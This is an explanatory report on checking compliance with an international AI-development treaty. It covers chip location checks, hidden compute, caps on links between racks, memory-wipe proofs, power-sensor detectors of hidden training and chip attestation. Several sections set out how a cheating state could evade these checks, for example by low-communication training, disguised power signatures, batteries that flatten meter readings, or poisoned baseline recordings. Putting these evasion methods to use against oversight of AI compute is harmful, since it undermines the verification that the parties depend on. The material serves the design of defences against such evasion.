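In October 2026 Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a study of location checks for enforcing American export controls. They compared five methods: in-person inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory management software and automatic geolocation. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and the timed replies described above, which they call ping-based location verification, met all four criteria.

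The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what the two methods would cost and how many diverted chips they would find in each. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings still have serious limitations, and that inspections would be a useful supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results. The study recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that enforces export controls, initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

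Location checks are expected to bring a modest benefit. They would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but the researchers consider it impossible to know how much smuggling this would deter. That may be enough for export controls. The bureau has very few resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and aims to break up large smuggling rings rather than stop every shipment. A treaty on AI development requires more, because if State B finds half of State A's missing chips, it still has to worry about how the other half are being used.

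### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced AI chips that leave the United States. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Commerce could choose among several mechanisms, including pings, statements by companies, and "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman objects that the word "periodic" doesn't guarantee surprise visits. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, emphasises that the bill rules out being read as requiring a remote "kill switch" on chips.

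By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The text released on 8 December includes the Chip Security Act, as AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports. The House could vote on the defence bill that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026).

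Nvidia already has software that might help check that all chips are declared. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. The company confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

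Even if the bill passes, it would cover only exported chips. The United States would learn about some of China's hardware, but China would learn nothing about America's, so a treaty would need a registry that covers both countries' chips.

### How much could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without an identified owner, leaving about a million, or 5 per cent of the world total, unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. To reach it, one state would have to gather nearly all the missing chips and hide about a gigawatt of power use. The estimate assumes that the known owners can account for all their chips, but a company that secretly helped its government could add to the hidden stock.

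They cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. If every chip counts as one H100, that is 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the total of about 20 million. A thousandth of the total, about 20,000 chips, falls within this range.

These shares limit what better checks elsewhere can achieve. Suppose an agreement slows training on monitored chips by a factor of 1,000, while a thousandth of the world's chips remain hidden and train at full speed. The 20 million monitored chips then do as much training as 20,000 chips did before, which is no more than the hidden ones do. If *h* is the hidden share and *s* the factor by which monitored training slows, total training slows by a factor of

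*1 ÷ [(1 − h) ÷ s + h]*

However large *s* becomes, the result never exceeds 1 ÷ *h*.

| Slowdown of monitored training | Total slowdown, 0.1% hidden | Total slowdown, 0.5% hidden | Total slowdown, 5% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.9 times | 9.6 times | 6.9 times |
| 100 times | 91 times | 67 times | 17 times |
| 1,000 times | 500 times | 167 times | 20 times |
| 10,000 times | 909 times | 196 times | 20 times |

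If 5 per cent of compute is hidden, tightening the limit from a hundredfold to a ten-thousandfold slowdown achieves almost nothing. If 0.1 per cent is hidden, tightening the limit to about a thousandfold is worthwhile, but the gains shrink quickly after that. An agreement that slows training only tenfold can tolerate a fair amount of hidden compute.

The formula counts operations without accounting for who performs them. A hidden project would have fewer staff and less room for experiments than an open industry, and it might have to split its chips among several sites. But it could use all its chips on a single dangerous model, while the world's declared chips are divided among many companies and tasks.

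The hidden share also changes over time. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* imagines the United States and China reaching a deal in 2029, and until such a deal, factories will go on selling chips that no shared registry covers. After it, new chips would be tracked, so the hidden share would shrink. If the world total doubled, a hidden million chips would fall from 5 per cent of it to 2.5 per cent. But better algorithms would let the same million chips train a stronger model. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect new methods of training over slow connections to make it easier to spread the chips across sites too small to find.

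## Which limits on data-centre networks and memory could be checked first?

An inspector who has found a declared chip still doesn't know what the chip is doing. Two of the simplest checks don't require access to anyone's data. The first makes the links between groups of chips too slow for training, and the second periodically erases everything the chips have stored.

### Slowing the links between racks

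AI chips are housed in cabinets called racks, which hold 72 chips each in one widely used Nvidia system. Very fast connections inside a rack let its chips work as a single machine, and many models can answer questions using just one rack. The backend links between racks can carry about 400 gigabytes per second. State B could have these links unplugged and send inspectors to confirm that they stay unplugged. But the frontend network, which carries prompts and answers, is often fast enough to also carry the gradients that racks exchange during training, so State B would also need a device that caps the speed of each rack's remaining connection.

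Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and an outside connection with enough bandwidth for tokens but not for gradients. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but not to the code running on them.

Proposed caps range from 100 megabytes per second (MB/s) down to 100 kilobytes per second (KB/s). The table shows their effect on a model with a trillion weights, whose gradient takes up a terabyte at one byte per weight. The last column is based on an assumed four bytes per token.

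| Speed of a rack's outside link | Time to send one gradient | Text it can carry each second |
|---|---|---|
| 400 GB/s (no cap) | 2.5 seconds | 100 billion tokens |
| 100 MB/s | 2.8 hours | 25 million tokens |
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 2.5 million tokens |
| 1 MB/s | 12 days | 250,000 tokens |
| 100 KB/s | 116 days | 25,000 tokens |

If a training step normally takes 10 seconds, a cap of 10 MB/s slows ordinary training about 10,000 times. The same cap would barely affect text services. Dividing Google's monthly text traffic by the size of its chip fleet gives an average of roughly 20 KB/s per rack. A busy rack needs more, and *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) puts the figure at about 1.4 MB/s for 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1 at full speed. The lowest proposed cap would therefore slow some legitimate work.

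Sarbakysh and Moskvin also built a small prototype from two linked machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and measured the traffic between them. Training two small language models used 1 to 3 GB/s on average, while answering text prompts used about 10 KB/s. They therefore proposed a limit of 1 MB/s, which would keep the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

Their monitor was software running on the prover's own machines, and they call it "trivially spoofable". It also took a reading only every 15 seconds, so it could miss short bursts. A treaty would need limiters that State B can inspect, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo has built a prototype with separate network processors. Inspectors would also have to rule out hidden cables and radio links, because a limiter has no effect on data that bypasses it.

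In return, State A reveals very little. The limiter measures the amount of traffic and can work on encrypted data, so State B never sees prompts, answers or model weights. State B might be able to infer something about which models are running from the amount of traffic.

### Training with little communication

State A could get around a cap by training in a way that needs less traffic. The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Each group of chips separately trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 100 steps. The groups then exchange only the overall change in their weights, combine the changes, and continue from the same updated model. Exchanging data once every 100 steps cuts the traffic about a hundredfold, and compression can cut it further.

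Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, took this method further than anyone before them. They trained a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, using up to 20 groups of chips at a time, most with eight chips each. They assumed that each group could send at most 110 megabits per second, or about 14 MB/s, which is close to the 10 MB/s cap in the table.

The groups exchanged updates every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 values, they sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This takes 896 bits, 146 times less than the 131,072 needed to send the whole block at full precision. Each group stored what it had not sent and added it to its next update. The exchange took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing, so the chips were busy 94.5 per cent of the time.

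The same figures give a rough estimate for a trillion-weight model. If the chips wait while an update is sent,

*slowdown = 1 + (time to send an update ÷ time to compute it)*

At four bytes per weight, the full update is 4 terabytes, which compression reduces to about 27 gigabytes. Sending this through a 10 MB/s cap takes 46 minutes. The thirty 10-second steps between updates take 5 minutes, so training slows about tenfold instead of 10,000-fold. A cap of 100 MB/s would reduce the speed by less than half. To restore a slowdown of about 900-fold, State B would have to lower the cap to 100 KB/s. Even if only a thousandth of the world's chips are hidden, there is little point in slowing training much more than this.

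This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Covenant-72B used about 160 chips at a time, while a frontier data centre has thousands of racks. Each group in the experiment downloaded every other group's updates, which thousands of racks could not do under the same cap. A central server could add the updates together first, but the racks would select different values to send, so the sum would be much harder to compress.

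The quality of the result is also hard to judge. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differed in their data and training methods, so the comparison doesn't show how much the slow links reduced Covenant-72B's quality.

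Newer work continues to improve the method but hasn't settled the question. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports results comparable to ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion weights, using eight groups of chips and about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The method also compared better with ordinary training as the models grew, which is bad news for State B. But a hundredfold saving alone would not bring the training of a very large model under the 10 MB/s cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that ordinary training of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 needs around 100 GB/s for each copy of the model. A hundredth of that is 1 GB/s, which is a hundred times the cap.

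*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies stay slightly out of step, so the chips spend less time waiting for each other. But copies drift further apart the longer they train separately, and *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes how this drift makes the combined update less accurate and the finished model worse. None of these experiments trained a trillion-weight model across thousands of racks with links as slow as the proposed caps.

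Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried a basic version of DiLoCo on their prototype. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still produced bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, which their monitor easily detected. A more careful cheat would compress the updates and send them slowly. For the 8-billion-weight model in the test, an update compressed as heavily as Covenant-72B's would take less than four minutes to send at 1 MB/s.

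Limiting the size of each group of chips could make it harder to train larger models. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes groups just large enough to run today's biggest models, with each group's network traffic capped at 125 MB/s. Training takes six to ten times as much memory as inference, so training a single copy of a model ten times larger than today's biggest would need the memory of at least 36 groups. Those groups would have to exchange data constantly, not just every few hundred steps. A router would also send incoming requests to groups at random, so that one group could not easily pass its results to another specific group.

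Lucid Computing estimates that this would make training such a model at least 350 times less efficient. An AI system produced the estimate, and nobody has tested the design. The figure could fall to about 25 times if the owner could choose which groups share a router. The design also doesn't cover models small enough to train within one group. At Lucid's lowest figure of 8 bytes per weight, the trillion-weight model in the example needs 8 terabytes, which would fit in the 13.5 terabytes a group has.

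Reinforcement learning raises a different problem because most of the work is inference, which the caps are designed to allow. The model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. State A could have its declared racks generate the attempts and use a few hidden chips to update the weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether network limits would prevent this.

### Proving that memory is empty

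Low-communication training depends on what each rack stores between exchanges, and a memory wipe would destroy it. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to prove that a wipe has taken place, even on hardware that State B doesn't trust:

1. State B sends the machines a short random number, called a seed.
2. The machines compute a very long series of values from the seed and write them over everything in their memory and on their disks.
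3. State B asks for the values at randomly chosen locations and allows only about a millisecond for each answer.
4. If the answers are correct and on time, the machines load a model whose hash is on an approved list.

If the values fill all the available space, no room is left for other data. A machine could keep some old data and compute the missing values only when asked. To prevent this, each value is a hash of several earlier ones, so computing a missing value requires a long chain of hashes. In Amodo's tests, the main processor could compute about 41,000 hashes in a millisecond, and the chain requires at least 65,536.

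The less data State A might want to hide, the more questions State B has to ask. Amodo estimates that a full rack has around 500 terabytes of memory and disk space. A secret model of 100 gigabytes would take up 0.02 per cent of this, and State B would need about 15,000 random questions for a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. The machines also have to fill all their memory and disks at the same time, since otherwise State A could move the model from one disk to another during the wipe.

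Amodo first wiped a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, overwriting more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory, as well as an attached disk. It then measured how fast a server with Nvidia H200 chips could compute the values used for overwriting. Scaling these measurements up to one tray of a newer GB200 rack gives an estimate of about 43 minutes for a wipe, not counting the disks.

The disks take much longer to wipe. Amodo's test disk was advertised at 4,000 MB/s but averaged about 160 MB/s over a full terabyte, which took an hour and 35 minutes to wipe. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disks would need over 24 hours. This is an extrapolation from one disk, and Amodo has not yet wiped a full rack.

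Even a 24-hour wipe might miss some data. Disks contain spare storage that ordinary software can't reach, possibly more than 100 terabytes in a full rack, and a state might be able to hide data there by reprogramming the disks' controllers. Network switches also have memory that a wipe might miss.

Amodo plans to try writing to all the disks in parallel and wiping only part of a system each time. It is also considering data centres that keep the disks outside the racks. Wipes would then need to cover only the working memory, which would bring the time back to about 43 minutes, and the racks could reload approved models from a separate store over a fast link. Another proposal is for State B's own servers to send random data through the backend cables. At 4 terabytes per second, they could fill 500 terabytes in about two minutes if the memory could accept data that quickly, but disks cannot.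 Cutting the power would be simpler, but some data can survive in memory chips for a short time.

A serious remaining weakness is that a different machine could store the required values and answer for the one under test. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, fetching data from another server adds one or two microseconds, so a limit of a millisecond is far too long to reveal it. The paper says there is no known demonstration that a timing test over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. The alternative is to physically disconnect the machines from each other during the test, which is easier if the backend cables have already been removed.

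### Why the two limits work better together

A cap alone gives State A as much time as it likes. A slow link will eventually deliver any amount of data, and a rack can go on training between deliveries. A wipe alone sets a deadline, but with fast links State A could restore a secret model within seconds. With both in place, the most new data a rack can receive before it is erased again is the speed of the link multiplied by the time between wipes:

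| Cap | Hourly wipes | Daily wipes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MB/s | 36 GB | 864 GB |
| 1 MB/s | 3.6 GB | 86 GB |
| 100 KB/s | 0.36 GB | 8.6 GB |

This matters for low-communication training because its small updates add up over many exchanges, until nearly every weight differs from the approved model. A wipe removes all these changes, along with the unsent parts of updates that each group was saving for later, as in Covenant-72B. To continue, State A would have to send the complete difference again. For a trillion weights at one byte each, that takes 28 hours at 10 MB/s, so a daily wipe would always happen before the transfer finished.

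Compression weakens this defence too. If State A could shrink the difference to a hundredth of its size, the resulting 10 gigabytes would get through in 17 minutes at 10 MB/s. At 100 KB/s it would again take 28 hours. Smaller models are harder to stop, since a 3-gigabyte model would get through in about eight hours even at 100 KB/s. The same calculation applies to reinforcement learning with hidden chips, because State A has to keep sending updated weights to its declared racks.

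A 43-minute wipe takes up 3 per cent of a rack's time if done once a day, but would take up 42 per cent if done after every hour of work. If the wipe also covered the disks, doing it daily would leave no time for anything else.

### The cost to ordinary users

Text output is easy to keep under a network limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also generated pictures and short videos to see whether these would exceed their 1 MB/s limit. Pictures came closest, with peaks of about 700 KB/s. Five-second video clips produced less traffic because the chips took so long to make each one. A rack of new chips could produce video much faster than the four older chips used in the test.

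Incoming data may be the bigger problem. An agent that operates a computer repeatedly receives images of the screen, and an agent working from live video would receive even more data. Lucid estimates that a fully used rack could take in 30 to 60 MB/s if most of its requests contained images, which is within its proposed cap of 125 MB/s. But at the capped speed, the rough estimate from Covenant-72B gives a slowdown of less than a factor of two for a trillion-weight model that fits in one rack. State B could set different caps for text and image services, but State A might then declare more racks as image services than it needs.

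Slow links between racks would also delay the transfer of caches. A model stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Operators often use one rack to read the prompt and another to write the answer, and move this cache between them. If each token takes up 30 kilobytes, the cache for a conversation of 100,000 tokens is 3 gigabytes and takes five minutes to cross a 10 MB/s link. Companies could instead keep each conversation within one rack, or inspectors could allow fast links within small clusters of racks, although larger clusters would give State A more capacity for training.

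Lucid's random router would make caching harder, because the next message in a conversation might go to a rack that hasn't processed the earlier ones and would have to process the whole conversation from the start. Lucid would also move web searches and code execution to machines outside the groups. It describes this move as the heaviest burden on developers. The move would be most disruptive for researchers who debug models interactively or write their own low-level code.

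## Can sensors outside the chip detect hidden training?

Network caps and memory wipes slow hidden training, but they don't reveal whether State A is attempting it. A sensor on the power supply might, because a chip draws current in a different rhythm when it trains a model than when it runs one. State B could attach such sensors to chips already in use.

### The rhythm of a training step

In each training cycle, the chip first runs examples forwards through the model and works backwards to the gradient, which takes a lot of arithmetic and draws a lot of power. The weight update that follows needs little arithmetic, but the chip has to read and rewrite the weights, so it spends much of this time waiting for memory and its power draw dips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) identifies the update as the part of training that stands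 out most.

In a large cluster, power also falls while the chips exchange gradients. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) use published measurements to estimate that each cycle of computing and exchanging takes about a second. The chips compute for 55 to 80 per cent of that time and draw about 30 per cent less power for the rest.

Inference has neither of these dips. A chip processes a prompt in a short burst of heavy arithmetic, then produces the answer token by token. The serving software adds and removes requests at every step, so the power draw rises and falls irregularly.

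An engineer can record this by clamping a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire, around the chip's power cable. Changes in the cable's current induce a small voltage in the coil. The coil doesn't touch the circuit, and it doesn't capture prompts, weights or code. State A's software can change the reading only by changing what the chip does.

A detailed recording could still reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp mention earlier attacks that used physical signals from chips to recover neural networks' designs and even their weights. State B can lower this risk by recording less. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million readings a second, but their results hardly changed when they kept only one reading in 256. Baker and colleagues also propose keeping the sensors off the internet and having inspectors read the logs on site, under the owner's supervision. State A could take apart a random sample of the sensors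 to look for hidden functions.

### Why total energy proves little

A simpler check would compare the total energy a chip used with the work its owner declared. But some operations take far more energy than others. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an Nvidia A100, depending mostly on the number format.

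Even if State B knows the format, the energy per operation in the tests ranged from 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules, so State B has to accept the higher figure as honest. If the declared work used only the lower figure, 1.1 picojoules per operation would be left over. The hidden operation that needs the least energy uses only about 0.5 picojoules, so the spare energy would be enough for two hidden operations for every declared one.

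The hidden work also needs free time on the chip. Allowing for both limits, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that a power meter could miss hidden work equal to as much as 1.16 times the chip's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. In an experiment, they hid work equal to 0.41 of the capacity without making the total look suspicious.

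The limit falls to 0.059 if State B can rerun the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed, and can assume that the hidden work resembles the measured language-model computations. But State B has no deployable way yet to observe the clock speed from outside the chip, so most researchers look for the rhythm of training instead.

### Classifiers built from examples of training

One way to recognise the rhythm is to build a classifier from recordings of training and of other work. Gargiulo and Kulp did this with a current probe on a single Nvidia H200, making 930 five-second recordings that covered 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier is a random forest, in which many simple decision trees vote. It first decides whether a recording shows AI work and, if so, whether that work is training or inference. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models it had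 not seen.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the chip's own readings instead. The researchers collected figures that Nvidia chips report, such as temperature, power and memory use, once a second. Their classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, and wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of other work as training. A classifier built with data from eight of the chip types was more than 99 per cent accurate on the ninth.

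These readings pass through software that State A controls, so they are useful only if chips can be made to report them accurately. An outside sensor avoids this problem and can detect activity that the chip's own readings miss. When Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's power at the wall socket, some disguises made its main processor work unusually hard. The power used by everything except the AI chip rose from about 70 or 80 watts to around 200, and the chip's readings showed none of this increase.

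Both teams also disguised training as other work, and detection was less consistent. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, testing each on a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the dip during the weight update raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also made training 28 to 69 per cent slower.

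Rahman and Tajdari played attacker and defender over five rounds, testing 20 families of disguise. New disguises often worked at first, but the classifier caught all of them once it had been trained on examples. In the last round the attacker could study the classifier, and some disguises then escaped detection up to 94 per cent of the time. After the researchers rebuilt the classifier using other attacks of this kind, it detected 43 to 87 per cent of the attacks it had not seen.

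Rahman and Tajdari call this last round a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier, but it could be normal under a treaty. Baker and colleagues want the monitoring equipment to have open designs and both sides to vet it, so State A might well know how the detector works. However, training spread over several chips was easier to detect than training on one. The classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of it, even when the method of disguise was new to the classifier, although the researchers tested no more than eight chips at a time.

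### A check that knows only permitted work

Scher and Thiergart suggested another approach, in which inspectors record the permitted work on State A's chips and later investigate any activity that doesn't match. State B then doesn't need to predict how State A might disguise training. Disguising training also becomes harder, because it must resemble the permitted work and not just look unlike training.

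Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this signature check on one H200 with a similar current probe. He recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip ran a small language model, trained it, did other work or sat idle. The permitted work was reading prompts, producing tokens and idling. The check works in four steps:

1. A program cuts the recordings of permitted work into five-second stretches and describes each by 25 features, such as how its fluctuations are spread over different frequencies.
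2. It learns what is normal by splitting these stretches into groups at random, again and again. A new stretch that ends up alone after only a few splits is unusual and gets a high score.
3. Separate recordings of permitted work set the threshold, so that about 5 per cent of those stretches score above it.
4. During monitoring, an alarm starts when three out of five consecutive stretches are above the threshold.

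The check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. Kimpson then ran it on a day of recordings in which 188 episodes of training, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes, were hidden among inference. It detected all 188, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

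A classifier that Kimpson built from examples recorded on the same chip also caught every episode. Classifiers built elsewhere were less dependable. He rebuilt two from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings and applied them to his own. The one built without examples of disguised training missed one disguised run completely. The one built with such examples caught that run but labelled all the permitted prompt reading as training. State B could not have known which mistake to expect.

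A different drawback of the signature check is that an alarm means only that the work was undeclared. The check was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time when the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI. It also flagged a run that performed all the steps of training but discarded the results.

State A would therefore have to declare every kind of work in advance, and inspectors would have to record all of it. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the check flagged every stretch of prompt reading. The recordings also have to cover several days, since a check based on a short sample from one day flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days. He didn't test how well the method works for a company that runs hundreds of models and changes them often.

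His results also come from a single chip and a model of 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the trillion-weight models an agreement would focus on. He did not test disguises that adapt to the detector, or the disguise that worked best in the other two studies.

### Loud and silent failures

If the recordings of permitted work are wrong, the check can fail in two ways. Kimpson calls a failure loud if it sets off alarms during permitted work. In one test he used only recordings of token production, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. A loud failure makes the monitor useless, but State B can see that something is wrong and add the missing recordings.

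A silent failure is more dangerous. Kimpson again left idling out of the recordings that define normal work, but this time included it in those that set the threshold. The program scored idling as so unusual that the threshold rose above the scores for hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

State A could deliberately cause a silent failure by training a model while inspectors make the recordings that set the threshold. When training made up only about 5 per cent of those recordings, the check no longer caught the best-hidden of Kimpson's runs. Inspectors therefore have to be sure what the chip is doing while they record it, a problem much like proving that a reference warhead is genuine.

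State B can check for silent failures with a positive control, in which the chip openly runs some training to see whether the alarm goes off. In the test where idling had raised the threshold, the broken monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training, so one control would have exposed the fault. But after Kimpson mixed training into the threshold recordings, the monitor still flagged over 99 per cent of ordinary training while missing the best-hidden run entirely. A positive control reveals this kind of fault only if it is about as well hidden as the training State B wants to catch. State B therefore has to think of likely disguises, which the signature check was supposed to make unnecessary.

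### From one chip to 200,000

One alarm in 8.8 hours sounds like very few. But if every chip in a data centre with 200,000 chips had a sensor and the same rate of false alarms, there would be about 23,000 an hour:

*200,000 chips ÷ 8.8 hours ≈ 23,000 alarms per hour*

Even this figure rests on very little evidence. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the only alarm came while it was idle. Kimpson monitored less than half an hour of permitted token production and no prompt reading.

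| Detector and permitted work | Alarms observed | Alarms per hour for 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check, idling and producing tokens | 1 in 8.8 hours | 23,000 |
| Signature check, producing tokens only | 0 in 0.475 hours | Between 0 and 1.3 million |
| Classifier, producing tokens only | 3 in 0.475 hours | 1.3 million |

The range in the second row reflects how short the test was. If no alarm occurs in *T* hours, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *T* per hour, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that 200,000 chips would produce less than one false alarm an hour in total, State B would need 600,000 chip-hours of permitted work without an alarm. A thousand chips could complete this work in 25 days.

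False alarms from idle chips should be easy to dismiss with an ordinary power meter, because an idle A100 draws less than 100 watts and a fully busy one draws about 370.

Checking chips in groups would reduce the remaining false alarms. A large training run uses many chips at once, while false alarms might occur on one chip at a time. Suppose State B investigates only when at least five of the 72 chips in a rack start an alarm within the same minute. If false alarms are independent and each chip has one every 8.8 hours, the number State B has to investigate would fall from 23,000 an hour to about one a day for the whole site.

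The alarms may not be independent, though, because the chips in a rack share power and cooling and often run the same software. One update could set off all their alarms together. State A could also use only four chips in each rack for hidden training, which would still give it 11,000 chips. The network caps would make it harder for these chips to work together, and State B could investigate any chip whose alarm lasts for hours.

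Another option is to count an alarm only when a second detector also raises one. On Kimpson's test day, the classifier raised no alarms while the chip was idle and the signature check raised none during token production, so requiring both would have produced no false alarms. But State A would then have to fool only one of them. If a second check instead dismissed 99 of every 100 false alarms, 230 an hour would remain, and someone would have to resolve those, for instance by rerunning the recorded work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but doesn't by itself show a violation.

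### One meter for a whole building

State B could also group the chips physically by measuring the power used by a whole rack or building. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data centre, whereas measuring each chip precisely could require changes to the servers. Inspectors would also have to check for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

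A large training run should be visible at this scale because its chips work in step. If 10,000 chips raise and lower their power together, the total swing is 10,000 times that of one chip. If they fluctuate independently, the swings mostly cancel out, and the total is only about 100 times (the square root of 10,000) that of one chip.

Kimpson and colleagues tested this in a simulation, using a method that tracks the rhythm of training even when its speed drifts and needs only two meter readings a second. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute stretches, with false alarms in 1 per cent of stretches without training, or about three a day for each meter. Combining the evidence from a whole day reduced false alarms to roughly one in a thousand days.

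They also tried eight ways of disguising the beat. The most effective one hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute stretches, but the combined test caught 87 per cent of these runs within a day. Watching for longer would catch few of the others. In a small real training run, reaching the same result with this disguise took 93 per cent more computation, so a state that used it would lose nearly half of its hidden compute.

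No one has yet checked these figures against measurements from a real data centre. Some permitted work, such as bulk processing or reading prompts on dedicated groups of chips, also has a repeating pattern and could set off false alarms. If an agreement allows small training runs, their pattern would show up too, and the method can't measure a run's size.

Batteries may be a bigger difficulty. A battery that charges and discharges in time with the training cycle would make the power at the building's meter look flat. Data centres have an innocent reason to install such batteries, because large swings in demand cause problems for the electricity grid. State B could put a second meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, since the battery would have to follow the training cycle. But if the batteries are inside the racks, State B would again need thousands of meters,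 because they would have to go there too.

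## Can chips report truthfully on their own work?

A power sensor can detect the rhythm of training, but it can't identify the model or count the operations. The chip's circuits handle this information, so several proposals would use the chip to supply the evidence. State B would then have to trust a device that State A owns and that a company in one country or another designed and built.

### How a chip signs a report

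A signed statement by a chip about its identity, software or activity is called an attestation. It uses the same kind of secret key as a location check, but covers much more:

1. During manufacture, the chip generates a pair of keys. The private key stays inside it, and the public key goes into a registry. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, prefer this to copying in a key from another machine, which might keep a copy.
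2. When the chip starts up, it checks that its firmware carries the maker's signature, and it refuses to run anything else. A version number in protected memory stops the owner from going back to an older version with known flaws.
3. The processor sets up a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that other software on the machine can't read or change. The hardware hashes the code and data that go into it.
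4. State B sends a random number, and the processor signs this number together with the hashes.
5. State B checks the report. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes it, the signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the hashes must match a list that State B trusts, and the random number must be the one just sent, since State A could otherwise submit an old report.

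To confirm a model's identity, State B needs two hashes on its list, one for the weights and one for the program that runs them. It needs the program's hash because the same weights could also be trained further. Only the hashes leave the building, so the weights stay hidden. Someone still has to check beforehand that the program can answer requests but can't train.

Counting operations requires a meter that the owner can't reset. O'Gara and colleagues propose combining the meter with a counter that only goes up and keeps its value when the power is off. Suppose one chip's total rises by 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations in a day, and the declared jobs account for 3 × 10<sup>19</sup>. State A then has to explain the remaining 5 × 10<sup>18</sup>.

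The chips could also add up their counts before anyone sees them. If 1,000 chips each perform 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations for a training run, the total is 8 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The chips could exchange signed subtotals and release a single statement that the run stayed below 10<sup>24</sup> operations, without giving the exact total.

A report from a TEE covers only the work done inside it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a developer can run other software without checks. A meter that counts everything the chip does would reveal the extra work. State A could also leave half the chips out of the sum. To prevent this, the chips could encrypt the data they exchange and share keys only with declared partners, so an undeclared chip couldn't take part in the run.

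### What chips can already do

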